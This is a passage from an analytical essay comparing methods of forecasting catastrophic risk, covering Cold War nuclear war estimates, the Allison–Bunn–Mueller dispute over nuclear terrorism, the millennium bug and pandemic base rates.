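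Lundgren stresses that Petrov had no hard evidence that the alarm was false and broke standard procedure. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," Petrov told a reporter. A more obedient officer might have reported the alarm as real. But armies put people in such bunkers so that someone can judge whether an alarm makes sense, and Petrov's judgement was good. His superiors could also have doubted the alarm. Even Lundgren puts the chance of war at no more than 40% if Petrov had not called the alarm false.

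The wider literature contains the same disagreement. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* concludes that the world has been lucky, and that individuals have several times averted disaster by disobeying protocol. Tertrais's *“On the brink”—really?* (2017) examines 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and finds that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and the world was not close to war.

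Richard Feynman's objection to NASA's reading of the eroded O-rings implies that an incident supports confidence in a safeguard only if the safeguard worked as its designers intended. By that test, Petrov's case looks more like a narrow escape, since the Soviet system did not rely on officers breaking its rules. The submarine incident is harder to classify because accounts of it conflict.

Since none of the near misses led to nuclear war, a longer list of them is also a reason to think that the typical one was less dangerous. Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, listed twenty mishaps, mostly on the American side. Lundgren reports that Phillips assumed about forty for both sides together and thought that each might have had a 1% or even a 10% chance of starting a nuclear war. The chance of getting through all forty without a war would then be 67% at 1% each,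 but only 1.5% at 10% each.

### Three routes to 61 percent

Lundgren's estimate is the most complete many-route calculation of Cold War risk. He considers a crisis that leads directly to nuclear war, a mishap that someone mistakes for an attack, and a conventional war that turns nuclear. For each route, he estimates the chance of a trigger and the chance that it leads to nuclear war.

For crises, he averages Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates, which gives a 21% chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. He lowers this because no war or major attack followed, and he treats all the other Cold War crises combined as equal to one more Cuban missile crisis. His estimate for the whole crisis route is then about 14%.

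Lundgren gives each mishap a weight. A false warning of missile attack counts ten times as much as an ordinary peacetime mishap, because leaders would have fifteen minutes or less to decide whether to retaliate. The weights add up to 100 units, and he first assumes that each unit has a 10% chance of making someone mistakenly believe there is an attack. He then counts only one such mistake in the record, the Petrov incident, so he lowers the figure to 1.4%. Combined with his guesses about how often a mistake would lead to war, this gives a 35% chance of war from the mishaps of the Cold War.

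These two routes together come to 44%. Lundgren also estimates how likely nuclear war would be if the Cold War were rerun with crises and mishaps arriving at random. The risk from mishaps then rises to 44%, mainly because a major crisis might occur in the late 1970s or 1980s, when both sides were under pressure to launch as soon as they detected an attack. He adds a 19% chance that a conventional war would turn nuclear, based on the frequency of general wars before 1945. The three routes combined give 61%, or about 2.1% a year. He has already allowed for the fact that no war happened, so lowering the figure again for that reason would count the same evidence twice.

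The formula treats the three routes as independent, although a tense period makes all of them more dangerous. This could make the total too high, but even if the routes overlapped completely, the total could not be lower than 44%, the probability of the most likely route.

The inputs matter far more, and Lundgren had to assume most of them. Halving or doubling all ten main inputs in the optimistic direction lowers the total to 16%, and doing so in the pessimistic direction raises it to 95%. Removing just the Petrov incident lowers the risk from mishaps from 35% to 15%, and would lower the combined risk from crises and mishaps from 44% to about 27%. Lundgren counts the incident as a mistake by the Soviet command, even though Petrov, the officer on duty, got it right. A reader who thinks Petrov was just doing his job has good reason to reject the headline figure.

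### A model without a number

Baum and colleagues try to cover every way a nuclear war could begin, and find 14 scenarios. In six, a government that knows it is not under nuclear attack strikes first after a crisis or conventional war escalates. In the other eight, a government mistakenly believes it is under nuclear attack and retaliates. The cause of the mistake might be a military exercise, a computer fault, an accidental explosion or a terrorist bomb.

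If Mueller is right that no leader wanted war, a deliberate first strike was unlikely. But the eight scenarios based on mistaken retaliation don't require a leader to want war, and a crisis or conventional war can also escalate when neither side intends it.

The model calculates the yearly rate of nuclear war as

The rate of first strikes from threats and false beliefs is (rate of threats × chance that a threat leads to a first strike) + (rate of false beliefs × chance that a false belief leads to one).

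International tension can raise all four numbers at once. In a crisis, threats and some kinds of false alarm become more frequent, and leaders become more likely to act on both. A forecaster who estimated each number from an average year and then combined them would miss the most dangerous periods, when all four are high.

Baum and colleagues list 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War, but don't calculate a probability. They say doing so would require considerable guesswork because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war.

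Baum and colleagues also describe an earlier stepwise model, published by Hellman in 2008, that covers a single route to nuclear war. It starts with a 6% yearly chance of an event that could set off a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis. One in three such events becomes a crisis, a crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that use has a 10% to 50% chance of leading to full-scale war. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of full-scale war between 0.02% and 0.5%. The 6% is based on only three events, and Baum and colleagues note that with slightly different luck there might have been one or five.

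Hellman has since merged the first two steps, arguing that fewer parameters leave less room for error and unconscious bias. His later figure of 1% a year is at least twice the estimate from the chain. The two figures are compatible because the chain covered only one route, but he reached the higher one through a broader judgement about the danger, not by adding up the missing routes.

### Recent estimates

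After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Hellman compared each further year of that war to one round of Russian roulette, a risk of about 17%. The fighting continued for at least three more years without a nuclear war. At his figure, the chance of that outcome was 58%, so it is only weak evidence that he was too pessimistic.

Katzenstein (2025), in *The Missiles of 1962*, cites a much lower estimate by Nate Silver, who puts the risk of a large-scale nuclear war at around 0.35% a year. At that rate, the chance of no such war since 1949 was 76%. Katzenstein finds the figure not unreasonable but says it leads one to expect at least one nuclear war in the next 200 years, though it implies only about an even chance of one. He also doubts that a constant rate can describe the future, because memories of Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis are fading, and the taboo against using nuclear weapons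 is fading with them.

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a major conventional war between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea as a realistic possibility. Such a war might turn nuclear, and a limited nuclear war might then become an all-out one. The paper argues that forecasting can help governments manage this escalation. The early steps are the easiest to check. Hellman similarly suggests that analysts could concentrate on how often major crises occur, since at least one has already happened and they would not be estimating the rate of something unprecedented.

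## What happened when nuclear terrorism was estimated both ways?

After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001, many American officials feared that terrorists would use a nuclear bomb next. Over the next decade, experts' estimates of this danger ranged from near-certainty within ten years to less than one in three billion per attempt. The highest estimates were direct judgements, the lowest came from multiplying the probabilities of many steps, and one in between combined several routes with a short chain of steps. By December 2026 no terrorist had set off a nuclear bomb.

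### The high estimates

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former Pentagon official, made the best-known forecast. In his 2004 book *Nuclear Terrorism*, he wrote that, on the current path, a nuclear terrorist attack on America in the next decade was "more likely than not". In an article with the same title, Allison (2018) describes the forecast as covering an attack anywhere in the world, which is more likely than one in America. He bet colleagues $51 against their $49 that an attack would happen before the end of 2014, and lost.

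Allison called this his "considered judgment" and said a later forecast came from his gut. He had studied many ways terrorists might get a bomb, but he doesn't seem to have reached 51% by combining their probabilities, so his lost bets are weak evidence about how well many-route estimates work.

Senator Richard Lugar polled about 85 foreign policy experts in 2004 and 2005. Mueller (2010) reports in *Atomic Obsession* that they estimated, on average, a 29% chance of a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world within ten years, and that most expected terrorists to be responsible. A news headline cited by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) reported the result as a 70% chance of a nuclear terrorist act, probably because it included attacks with other weapons.

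The physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the hydrogen bomb, gave a much higher estimate. He told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20% a year. Arms Control Wonk (2007) pointed out that this compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, though its author would have put the risk about ten times lower.

### Four routes and three steps

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, showed where his number came from. Bunn (2006), in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, assumes that two terrorist groups are capable of trying, and that each has a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to get a bomb or the material for one. That gives 0.6 attempts a year, or six a decade. Each attempt follows one of four routes:

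| Route | Chance of choosing it | Chance that it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to a 20% chance of getting the material. The group then has a 40% chance of turning it into a working bomb and a 70% chance of delivering and detonating it. The chance that an attempt ends in an explosion is therefore

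0.20 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.056,

or 5.6%. At 0.6 attempts a year, this comes to 3.4% a year and 29% over ten years, which by coincidence is the same as the average in Lugar's survey.

The model combines stepwise and many-route reasoning. Its total is high because terrorists in the model make about six attempts a decade and need only one success, not because there are four routes. Each attempt uses only one route, so the 20% is a weighted average. A fifth route would raise it only if that route succeeded more often than the average of the other four.

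Bunn presents these inputs as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of building the bomb lowers the ten-year risk to 8%.

### Twenty barriers

John Mueller, who also thinks that people exaggerated the danger of nuclear war, made the low estimate. In the scenario he finds most plausible, terrorists bribe insiders to steal highly enriched uranium, then smuggle it abroad, build a crude bomb in a hidden machine shop and take it to the target. Mueller lists 20 barriers they would have to overcome, from finding a poorly guarded source of uranium to setting off an untested bomb that might be a dud.

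If terrorists have a 50% chance of clearing each of 20 barriers, which John Mueller considers generous to them, a single attempt has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success. If their chance at each barrier is one in three, which he considers more realistic, that falls to 1 in 3,486,784,401. Even a hundred attempts with a 50% chance at each barrier would give only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an explosion.

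Bunn's 5.6% is also for a single attempt, so the two estimates can be compared directly. It is nearly 60,000 times the higher of Mueller's two figures. Sorting Mueller's barriers into Bunn's three steps shows where they disagree:

| Step | Bunn | Number of barriers | Mueller, at 50% each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the material | 20% | 5 | 3% | 6 |
| Moving it and building a bomb | 40% | 10 | 0.1% | 410 |
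| Delivering and detonating the bomb | 70% | 5 | 3% | 22 |
| Whole attempt | 5.6% | 20 | 0.0001% | 59,000 |

The two estimates differ most in the middle step, which Mueller splits into ten barriers and Bunn covers with one number. The routes that Mueller leaves out explain much less of the difference. Insider theft alone accounts for 45% of the risk in Bunn's model, so adding the other three routes would only about double the risk from insider theft. The two estimates would roughly agree if terrorists had an 87% chance of getting past each of the 20 barriers.

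Weapons experts disagree about the middle step too. Allison's *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (2009) reports that American weapons laboratories built a simple nuclear device from commercially available parts without breaking any law, but these laboratories employ some of the world's best bomb designers. *Calming Our Nuclear Jitters*, a shorter version of Mueller's case published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites two Swiss government physicists who concluded that a terrorist group could hardly build a bomb. Garwin, despite his estimate of 20% a year, had earlier written that building one was possible but "not on a tight schedule and not with high confidence". That sounds closer to Bunn's 40% than to one in a thousand.

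Drug smuggling provides at least some relevant data on delivery. Allison cites figures suggesting that the authorities seize about 13% of the cocaine passing through Mexico towards the United States, while Mueller cites estimates that 35% to 70% of South American cocaine never arrives. Even at Mueller's highest estimate, 30% gets through. He reasonably replies that a drug smuggler can lose some shipments and carry on, whereas terrorists would have only one bomb. This is a good reason for terrorists not to try, but it doesn't make the bomb more likely to be caught.

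### Barriers that fall together

Mueller says he tried to make the barriers independent, but at least four of them depend on whether anyone notices that the uranium is missing. If nobody does, no one pursues the thieves across the country, no reward money tempts the smugglers, and neither the police nor the people checking cargo are on high alert. Allison objects that in 18 documented seizures of stolen uranium or plutonium, nobody had reported the material missing.

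Five other barriers involve keeping the workshop and its staff secret, and all of them are easier to overcome where the authorities are weak or sympathetic. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, ran a 12-acre chemical weapons factory without American intelligence noticing. The cult wasn't handling stolen uranium, but its example shows that a group that gets past one of these barriers may well get past the rest. Technical skill is another common cause, since it affects the choice of recruits, the design, the manufacture and the chance of a dud.

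Dependence can also work against the terrorists. Mueller notes that a group that recruits for loyalty may end up with less competent engineers. But the common causes probably matter more, and a small chance of an exceptional group can account for most of the overall probability of success. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a group is skilled and well hidden enough to have a 90% chance of passing each barrier, and a 99% chance that it is an ordinary group with a 50% chance at each. The average chance at the first barrier is still about 50%, but the chance of passing all 20 is about 1 in 800.

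Mueller concedes that a few barriers interact, but argues that even a thousandfold correction to his estimate of one in 3.5 billion would leave one in 3.5 million. A thousandfold correction is too small. Even if ordinary groups have a one in three chance at each barrier, a 1% chance of an exceptional group makes the overall probability about one in 800, more than four million times his figure. To defend one in 3.5 billion, he would have to be extremely confident that no such group exists.

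A group may also get more than one try at a barrier. If it could try each one three times, with a 50% chance each time, it would pass each with probability 87.5% and all 20 with probability 7%, slightly more than Bunn's 5.6%. Allowing three tries at every barrier is too generous, because a group that loses its uranium to the police can't simply try again. But it could look for another source, recruit another engineer or recast a faulty part. Allowing three tries at just five of the barriers raises the chance of passing all 20 from one in a million to about 1 in 64,000.

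Allison also objects that some barriers are unnecessary, such as having a technically skilled team waiting in the target country. Mueller partly agrees, noting that terrorists who set off the bomb aboard a ship in port could avoid much of the last four barriers. Removing all four would raise the chance sixteenfold, to about 1 in 65,000.

Allison also argues that terrorists would have to complete some steps before they could attempt to get the material, so those steps should count as certain. This is correct only if the number of attempts includes only those by groups that completed the earlier steps. Otherwise the calculation leaves out the difficulty of those steps.

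These are mostly the mistakes that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Mueller's estimate is a clearer example than Silver's forecast because Mueller published his argument for treating the stages as independent. But hardly anyone could have supplied the right conditional probabilities, since the twentieth applies to a group that has already done 19 things no terrorist group is known to have done.

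### Twenty years without an attack

For each forecast, the table shows the probability of 20 years without an attack, assuming a constant rate, and how strongly such a period favours Mueller's figure over that forecast. The calculation for Mueller assumes a dozen attempts, each with a 50% chance of clearing each barrier.

| Forecast | Chance of no attack in 20 years | Odds favouring Mueller's figure |
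|---|---|---|
| Garwin: 20% a year | 1% | 87 to 1 |
| Allison: 51% a decade | 24% | 4 to 1 |
| Bunn and the Lugar survey: 29% a decade | 50% | 2 to 1 |
| Bunn, with two steps halved: 8% a decade | 84% | 1.2 to 1 |
| A risk of 1 in 1,000 a decade | 99.8% | 1.002 to 1 |
| Mueller: about 1 in 90,000 in total | 99.999% | (none) |

Garwin's forecast looks badly wrong, while Allison's looks only doubtful. Someone who favored Allison over Mueller by 4 to 1 in 2004 should now consider them about equally credible. Bunn's model and the Lugar survey covered only ten years, and both imply a 71% chance of no attack in that time.

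Allison similarly defends himself by comparing each decade to tossing a coin with a 51% chance of landing heads, and notes that two tails in a row would happen about one time in four. He adds that it would take a lifetime of decades without an attack to prove him wrong, but at that rate the chance of no attack would fall below 5% after about 42 years.

Allison's second forecast, written in 2018 from the perspective of the end of 2017, gave at least a 51% chance of an attack in the decade ending in 2024. Three years of that decade had already passed without one, so the forecast implied a chance of about 10% a year for the remaining seven, compared with 7% a year in his 2004 forecast. No attack happened in those seven years either.

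The absence of attacks gives almost no evidence about whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million per decade, but the difference matters a great deal for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Bunn estimates that an attack would cost $4 trillion. At that cost, the expected loss is $400 million a year if the risk is one in a thousand per decade, and $400,000 a year if it is one in a million.

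### Did better security lower the risk?

Allison's 2004 forecast applied only if governments did no more than they were already doing, but they did more. According to Allison, 52 countries had material that could be used in nuclear weapons in 1991, 38 in 2009 and 24 by 2016. Ukraine had given up the last of its material, including enough for 15 bombs, by 2012, two years before Russia seized Crimea and fighting began in Ukraine's east. The United States also killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. American intelligence agencies, quoted by CSBA, a defence think tank, judged that the campaign had dealt "a significant blow" to the group's near-term efforts to develop unconventional weapons.

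Protecting nuclear material makes sense whichever estimate is right, because terrorists can't produce it themselves. *Securing the Bomb 2010* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2010) bases its case for action on this and acknowledges that nobody knows the real likelihood of an attack. Mueller also supports securing the stockpiles and agrees that Russia's became much safer.

Bunn calculates that better security could cut the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%, and that a modestly successful campaign against terrorist groups would cut it to 9.4%. The 9.4% is a mistake, because he reduced the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% chance per attempt. The correct figure is 15%, so either policy would roughly halve the risk.

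The 2004 warning may therefore have been partly a self-defeating forecast. If precautions halved the yearly risk after the first decade, the chance of 20 years without an attack would rise from 24% to 34% under Allison's original estimate, and the absence of an attack would be even weaker evidence against that estimate. This reasoning doesn't apply to his 2018 forecast, because he had already taken the precautions into account and thought that North Korea's growing arsenal and the end of American cooperation with Russia had offset them.

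### What the known attempts add

Terrorists' failed attempts provide some evidence about the individual steps. Bunn counted between three and six known attempts to get a nuclear bomb or the material to make one in the 15 years before 2006. He assumed a higher rate because some attempts might have gone undetected. With only the known attempts, his estimate of the ten-year risk would fall from 29% to between 11% and 21%.

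Al-Qaeda plainly had some interest in a bomb. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and in 2001 he met two Pakistani nuclear scientists. But Issues in Science and Technology notes that they were experts in processing nuclear material, not in designing bombs. Files on an al-Qaeda computer showed a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly crude chemical ones. With that budget, al-Qaeda was probably not the exceptional group that would make Mueller's figure far too low.

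Bunn (2008), in *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, describes how two armed teams attacked South Africa's Pelindaba facility in November 2007, where the government stored hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. The attackers left without any uranium. The attack shows that armed outsiders were willing to raid such a site, but not that they wanted the uranium or could have made a bomb from it.

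Bunn's model can also be tested against how often terrorists got the material. At 0.6 attempts a year, they should have made about 12 attempts since 2006, and if each had a 20% chance of success, the chance that all of them failed is only 7%. No terrorist group is publicly known to have succeeded. This is stronger evidence against his inputs than the absence of an explosion, which had a 50% chance under his model. Either terrorists made fewer attempts than he assumed, or they succeeded less often, or a group got the material without anyone finding out. The last possibility is hard to rule out because the known thefts often went unnoticed at first.

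## Why did the millennium bug do little harm when a pandemic did come?

Nobody can say how much of the absence of nuclear terrorism is due to better security, because there is no similar world with unguarded uranium to compare with ours. The year 2000 computer problem (Y2K, or the millennium bug) also prompted frightening forecasts and did little harm. It allows a better test because some governments and firms had spent heavily on repairs while others had done almost nothing. Warnings of a pandemic, by contrast, proved right when COVID-19 came, and governments had done too little about them.

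### One fault in many machines

When computer storage was expensive, programmers saved space by leaving out the century and writing 1965 as 65. Martyn Thomas, who ran the accountancy firm Deloitte's international Y2K services, explains in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017) that they did not expect their programs to last until 2000. A program that subtracts a birth year of 60 from 00 gets an age of minus 60. Two-digit years caused errors well before 2000. In 1992, a 104-year-old American woman was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because her birth year was recorded as 88.

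The same shortcut was in payrolls, bank accounts and stock records, and in the chips inside lifts, factory controls and medical equipment. Each was a possible route to a breakdown. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson (1999) published *The Millennium Bug* three weeks before the date. It repeats Thomas's point that European air travel depended on more than two hundred systems besides air traffic control, from fuel pipelines to baggage handling. If two hundred systems each had a 99% chance of working and the failures were independent, the chance that all of them would work was only 13%.

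These routes had a common cause, and as with the mortgages, the danger was that many systems would fail together. A company can usually cope when one supplier fails, but people feared Y2K because it might disrupt all of a company's suppliers in the same week.

### The forecasts

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank's American securities business, made the best-known numerical forecast. He first put the chance of a severe global recession at 30%, then raised it to 60% (American Banker, *Economist Warns of Recession from Year-2000 Bug*) and, by July 1998, to 70% (American Banker, *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause*, 1998). He thought American output could fall by 5% over one or two years, perhaps because banks would stop lending to companies whose computers looked likely to fail. He doesn't seem to have calculated the 70% from separate routes to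 recession.

The American economy kept growing through 2000, and the mild recession of 2001 had other causes. Yardeni's forecast left a 30% chance that the bug would not cause a recession, so this outcome was only about three times as likely under a forecast that put the risk at 5%. According to Archives of IT, the research company Forrester predicted more boldly that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems.

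In July 1998 Anderson gave Cambridge University a forecast that covered every outcome. He put the chance of serious national disruption in Britain at 5%, of lesser disruption at 15%, of indirect damage from business failures abroad at 60%, and of no measurable economic damage at 20%. As with the RAND panel's routes to war, listing more possibilities could not have raised the total. He still gave only 20% to the outcome closest to what happened, and described that outcome as "quite possible but don't bet on it".

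A mistaken estimate of how many embedded chips (the small processors built into other equipment) would fail did much to make the danger look worse. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested 0.001%, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. It should have expected 800 failures at the 2% rate, but at 0.001% the chance of even one was about one in three.

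Counting faulty chips also didn't show whether the faults mattered. The UN-backed International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000) found that when such equipment "failed", it often gave managers wrong information without interrupting service. Each route to disaster was a chain of steps. A chip had to use dates, mishandle the year 2000 and stop something important, and the staff had to have no way around it. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates and that 4% of those had a problem, which comes to about three controllers. Forecasters who considered only the first step or two made the opposite mistake to a sceptic who adds unnecessary steps.

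### What broke and what the repairs cost

Quite a lot did go wrong. Thomas lists fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns, an oil pumping station stoppage that cut off supplies to Istanbul, and a New York customer billed $91,250 for renting a film. In the most serious British case, a laboratory computer system in nine hospitals miscalculated mothers' ages from January 2000, and more than 150 pregnant women got wrong test results. The error was found after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

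The official count of incidents is certainly too low. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported none to the international centre, although reliable news services had described many there. But firms could hide a failure from the public only if they fixed it quickly, so the missing incidents were probably small.

The United States spent about $100 billion on the millennium bug. Worldwide estimates range from $200 billion for private organisations alone to $500 billion in total, though Thomas admits that the evidence for these worldwide figures is poor.

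### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The officials in charge thought the work to fix the bug had prevented serious harm. John Koskinen, who coordinated the White House effort, argued in USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000) that the quiet date change showed the work had succeeded. The Senate committee concluded that the spending was necessary, and the international centre wrote that without the work, the bug would have disrupted everyday life in many parts of the world.

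These reviews came from people who had urged or organised the repairs, so the tests are better evidence. When a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, the computers shut the reactor down. Chrysler did the same at a car plant in 1997, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missile would not have fired. An accounting package at the bank where Anderson worked in the 1980s was going to fail in stages, beginning with 180-day deposits 180 days before the millennium, and the bank eventually spent a large sum on repairs.

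John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had been sceptical before the date, argues in *The Y2K scare* (2004) that most of the money spent on the bug was wasted. If the repairs had prevented a disaster, he reasons, people who made few repairs should have suffered one. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Yet nothing much happened in either place, or in the unprepared countries from which the American and Australian governments had planned to evacuate most of their embassy staff.

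Small firms are an even larger test. *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* (Hoover, 2000) reports that about 1.5 million American small businesses made no preparations. If each had faced even a 10% chance of serious trouble, about 150,000 would have had it in January, but the government's small business agency received no panicked calls on the first working day. In Britain, Accountancy Age's *Bug-free new year* (2000) found that only 4% of more than 250 finance directors at smaller companies reported any effect.

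Anderson had predicted this. Cambridge's 150 or so departments and colleges, which range from hospital clinics to kitchens, had surveyed all their systems. They found plenty of bugs, but none that would have done serious harm if ignored until January. For example, if an electronic door failed, somebody could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour. He concluded that small business owners who were doing nothing were behaving rationally.

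Defenders of the repairs reply that those who did little benefited from other people's work. Repairing a line of code in business software cost $1 to $2 in 1996, and experts expected the price to pass $4. Instead, it fell to a few cents because programmers built tools that found the faults automatically. Late starters also learned which equipment they could safely ignore. Multinational companies also helped. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*, a news article from the time, reports that Motorola helped its Asian suppliers find faults and paid for support that kept Italian paging and radio networks running.

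Quiggin finds this hard to reconcile with the official account that vast numbers of devices had to be checked one by one, and asks why Australia didn't wait and copy Italy. Part of the answer is that someone had to go first and pay for the tools. Italy is also a weaker example than it looks, because it did spend money on the problem. Thomas quotes figures for 1999 that put spending at about $97 per telephone line in Italy, half the $195 in the United States. Bulgaria, at $2, is a much better example for Quiggin, though it also depended less on computers.

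Quiggin also makes an argument that didn't need hindsight. Gartner, a consultancy, had estimated that 35% of the failures would come during 1999, as companies started handling dates in 2000. No critical system had publicly failed by the end of 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero. That is slightly too confident. Even if three critical failures had been expected in 1999, there was a 5% chance of seeing none, and five or six more would still have been expected later. But the lack of public failures in 1999 was strong evidence that there wouldn't be hundreds.

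Each explanation seems right about different machines. Large financial systems depended on dates, did work that was hard to do by hand and failed when engineers tested them, so the repairs probably prevented losses. Small firms and most embedded chips were never in much danger, and the feared collapse of civilisation depended mainly on the chips failing.

Neither side had much reason to find out whether the repairs had been necessary. Quiggin points out that a manager who proposed waiting for things to break would be blamed if they did, while one who repaired everything could claim credit if nothing happened. Australia's only official report on its programme, which cost an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, ran to 17 pages and did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that hardly anyone had changed their mind.

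### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Where the repairs did work, the warnings were self-defeating forecasts, as forecasts may also have been for Apollo's engineers. Such forecasts are hard to score and sometimes hard to make. Suppose a government will act only if forecasters put a risk above 20%, and that acting would lower the risk from 50% to 5%. Any forecast above 20% would lower the risk to 5%, and any other forecast would leave it at 50%, so no single number can be accurate. The essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* therefore recommends conditional forecasts. In this example, the forecast would be 50% if the government does not act and 5% if it does, which is accurate whatever the government decides.

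Someone who wants an overall figure has to estimate the response as well. If a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance of action, the overall risk is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%.

Stefan Schubert, in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, thinks people usually make the mistake of assuming that others will not react to a danger they can see coming. He calls this *sleepwalk bias*. One cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out what people will do about it. Another is that people blur the difference between predicting what will happen and warning of what will happen if nobody acts. They may have a motive to do so, because everyone knows that somebody will act, so a warning about what would happen otherwise does not frighten people. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the Y2K threat partly to get attention for it.

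Yardeni's forecast fits this description. He said in July 1998 that world leaders' response "has been pathetic", and noted that the main industrial powers had listed Y2K last among 25 topics at their summit. He also hoped that a crash programme would reduce the damage, so his 70% was partly a warning. The response then grew quickly. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first UN meeting on Y2K in December 1998, and Koskinen thought half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries sent delegates to the second meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all had a serious national programme by then. The Senate committee admits that it may have underestimated how much repair work people did in the last two months of 1999.

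Sleepwalk bias can't explain the mistaken forecasts about embedded chips, though. They were wrong about the machines and would have been wrong even if nobody had reacted.

Schubert's evidence is a handful of disasters that didn't happen, including Y2K. One commenter under his post offered the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis as counterexamples, and another pointed out that only a representative sample of warnings could settle the question. Schubert still expects people to sleepwalk into disaster when a danger arrives too fast, is hard to observe, seems less pressing than other concerns, divides people who need to cooperate, or proves technically harder to fix than they thought.

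Y2K had almost none of these features. In The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, the Australian Treasury points out that everyone knew the exact date and could plan for it. Engineers could see the danger in advance by setting a clock forward. Most organisations gained from repairing their own systems even if nobody else repaired theirs, and the repairs were easier than expected.

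### The pandemic that came

Nobody can know in advance when a new pandemic virus will emerge, or test for it before it exists. Rendall writes that experts widely expected a pandemic within the next few decades and warned governments for years to prepare, but COVID-19 still caught governments unready, notably in the United States. He calls it a "predictable surprise", a disaster that leaders had all the information they needed to foresee, and cites research showing that people underestimate pandemics until they live through one.

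"Within the next few decades" gives a period but no probability, though past pandemics suggest one. Many different viruses could start a pandemic, in many different places. Building an estimate from these routes would require knowing how often each virus infects people and how likely it is to spread, and nobody knows either very well. The historical record makes most of that work unnecessary. There were four influenza pandemics in the 120 years before 2020, in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. That count already includes the effect of anything the viruses and places had in common, so a forecaster has to combine only the years. A rate of one pandemic every 30 years gives about a 29% chance in a decade and 64% in three decades.

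Four events give only a rough estimate of the rate. If the true rate had been twice that estimate, there would have been a 10% chance of four or fewer events, and if it had been half, a 14% chance of four or more. The plausible rates therefore span a factor of about four, whereas the two estimates of a terrorist's chance of exploding a nuclear bomb differed by a factor of nearly 60,000.

COVID-19 came well within the period, but it fits the record less well in other ways. It was caused by a coronavirus, so anyone who had counted only influenza had left out the route that mattered. It also killed many more people than three of the four influenza pandemics. Only the 1918 pandemic exceeded the roughly seven million deaths that governments have officially attributed to COVID-19. One such event in 120 years suggests about an 8% chance in a decade, but a rate based on a single event could easily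 be several times too high or too low. The record was therefore good enough for forecasting a pandemic, but much less so for forecasting one this deadly.

Y2K had no such record, because computers had never been through a change of century. The nearest comparisons suggested that it would be mild. Quiggin notes that every leap year must have produced date errors, none serious enough to make the news. Anderson remembered computer companies claiming that the average firm could not survive long without its machines. But when an IRA bomb in the City of London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms in the early 1990s, no firm was reported to have closed. Even so, worry about Y2K helped persuade him in 1996 to buy a secluded house with a wood stove and a well, though by December 1999 the well had broken and he wasn't sure he could be bothered to fix it.

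### When a response closes many routes

The Y2K routes shared one fault, so people could reuse most of the work of closing them. A tool that found two-digit years in one company's software could find them in another's, and a manufacturer's patch worked on every machine of the same model. Many organisations also had extra staff on duty that night or switched to manual operation, which helped whatever the fault was, so they could handle even failures nobody had predicted.

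A shared response can also create new routes to harm. A botched Y2K repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. An Australian utility that had hastily replaced its systems could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and needed a government rescue. Some repairs only postponed the problem. Many programmers kept two-digit years and set the computer to read 00 to 19, say, as 2000 to 2019, so the same fault would recur in 2020.

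Pandemic viruses have much less in common than the date errors behind the millennium bug. A vaccine against one virus usually does nothing against the next, and health officials ended the SARS outbreak in 2003, but that did not stop another coronavirus from spreading in 2020. Staying at home and wearing masks work against many viruses at once, and influenza almost disappeared in many countries during the first winter of COVID-19. But people adopt such measures only after an outbreak has begun, and they can't keep them up for decades.

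The risk of a pandemic also returns every year, whereas most of the danger from Y2K ended once the date had changed. If governments permanently cut the rate of pandemics to half its historical level, the chance of at least one pandemic in 30 years would fall only from 64% to 40%.

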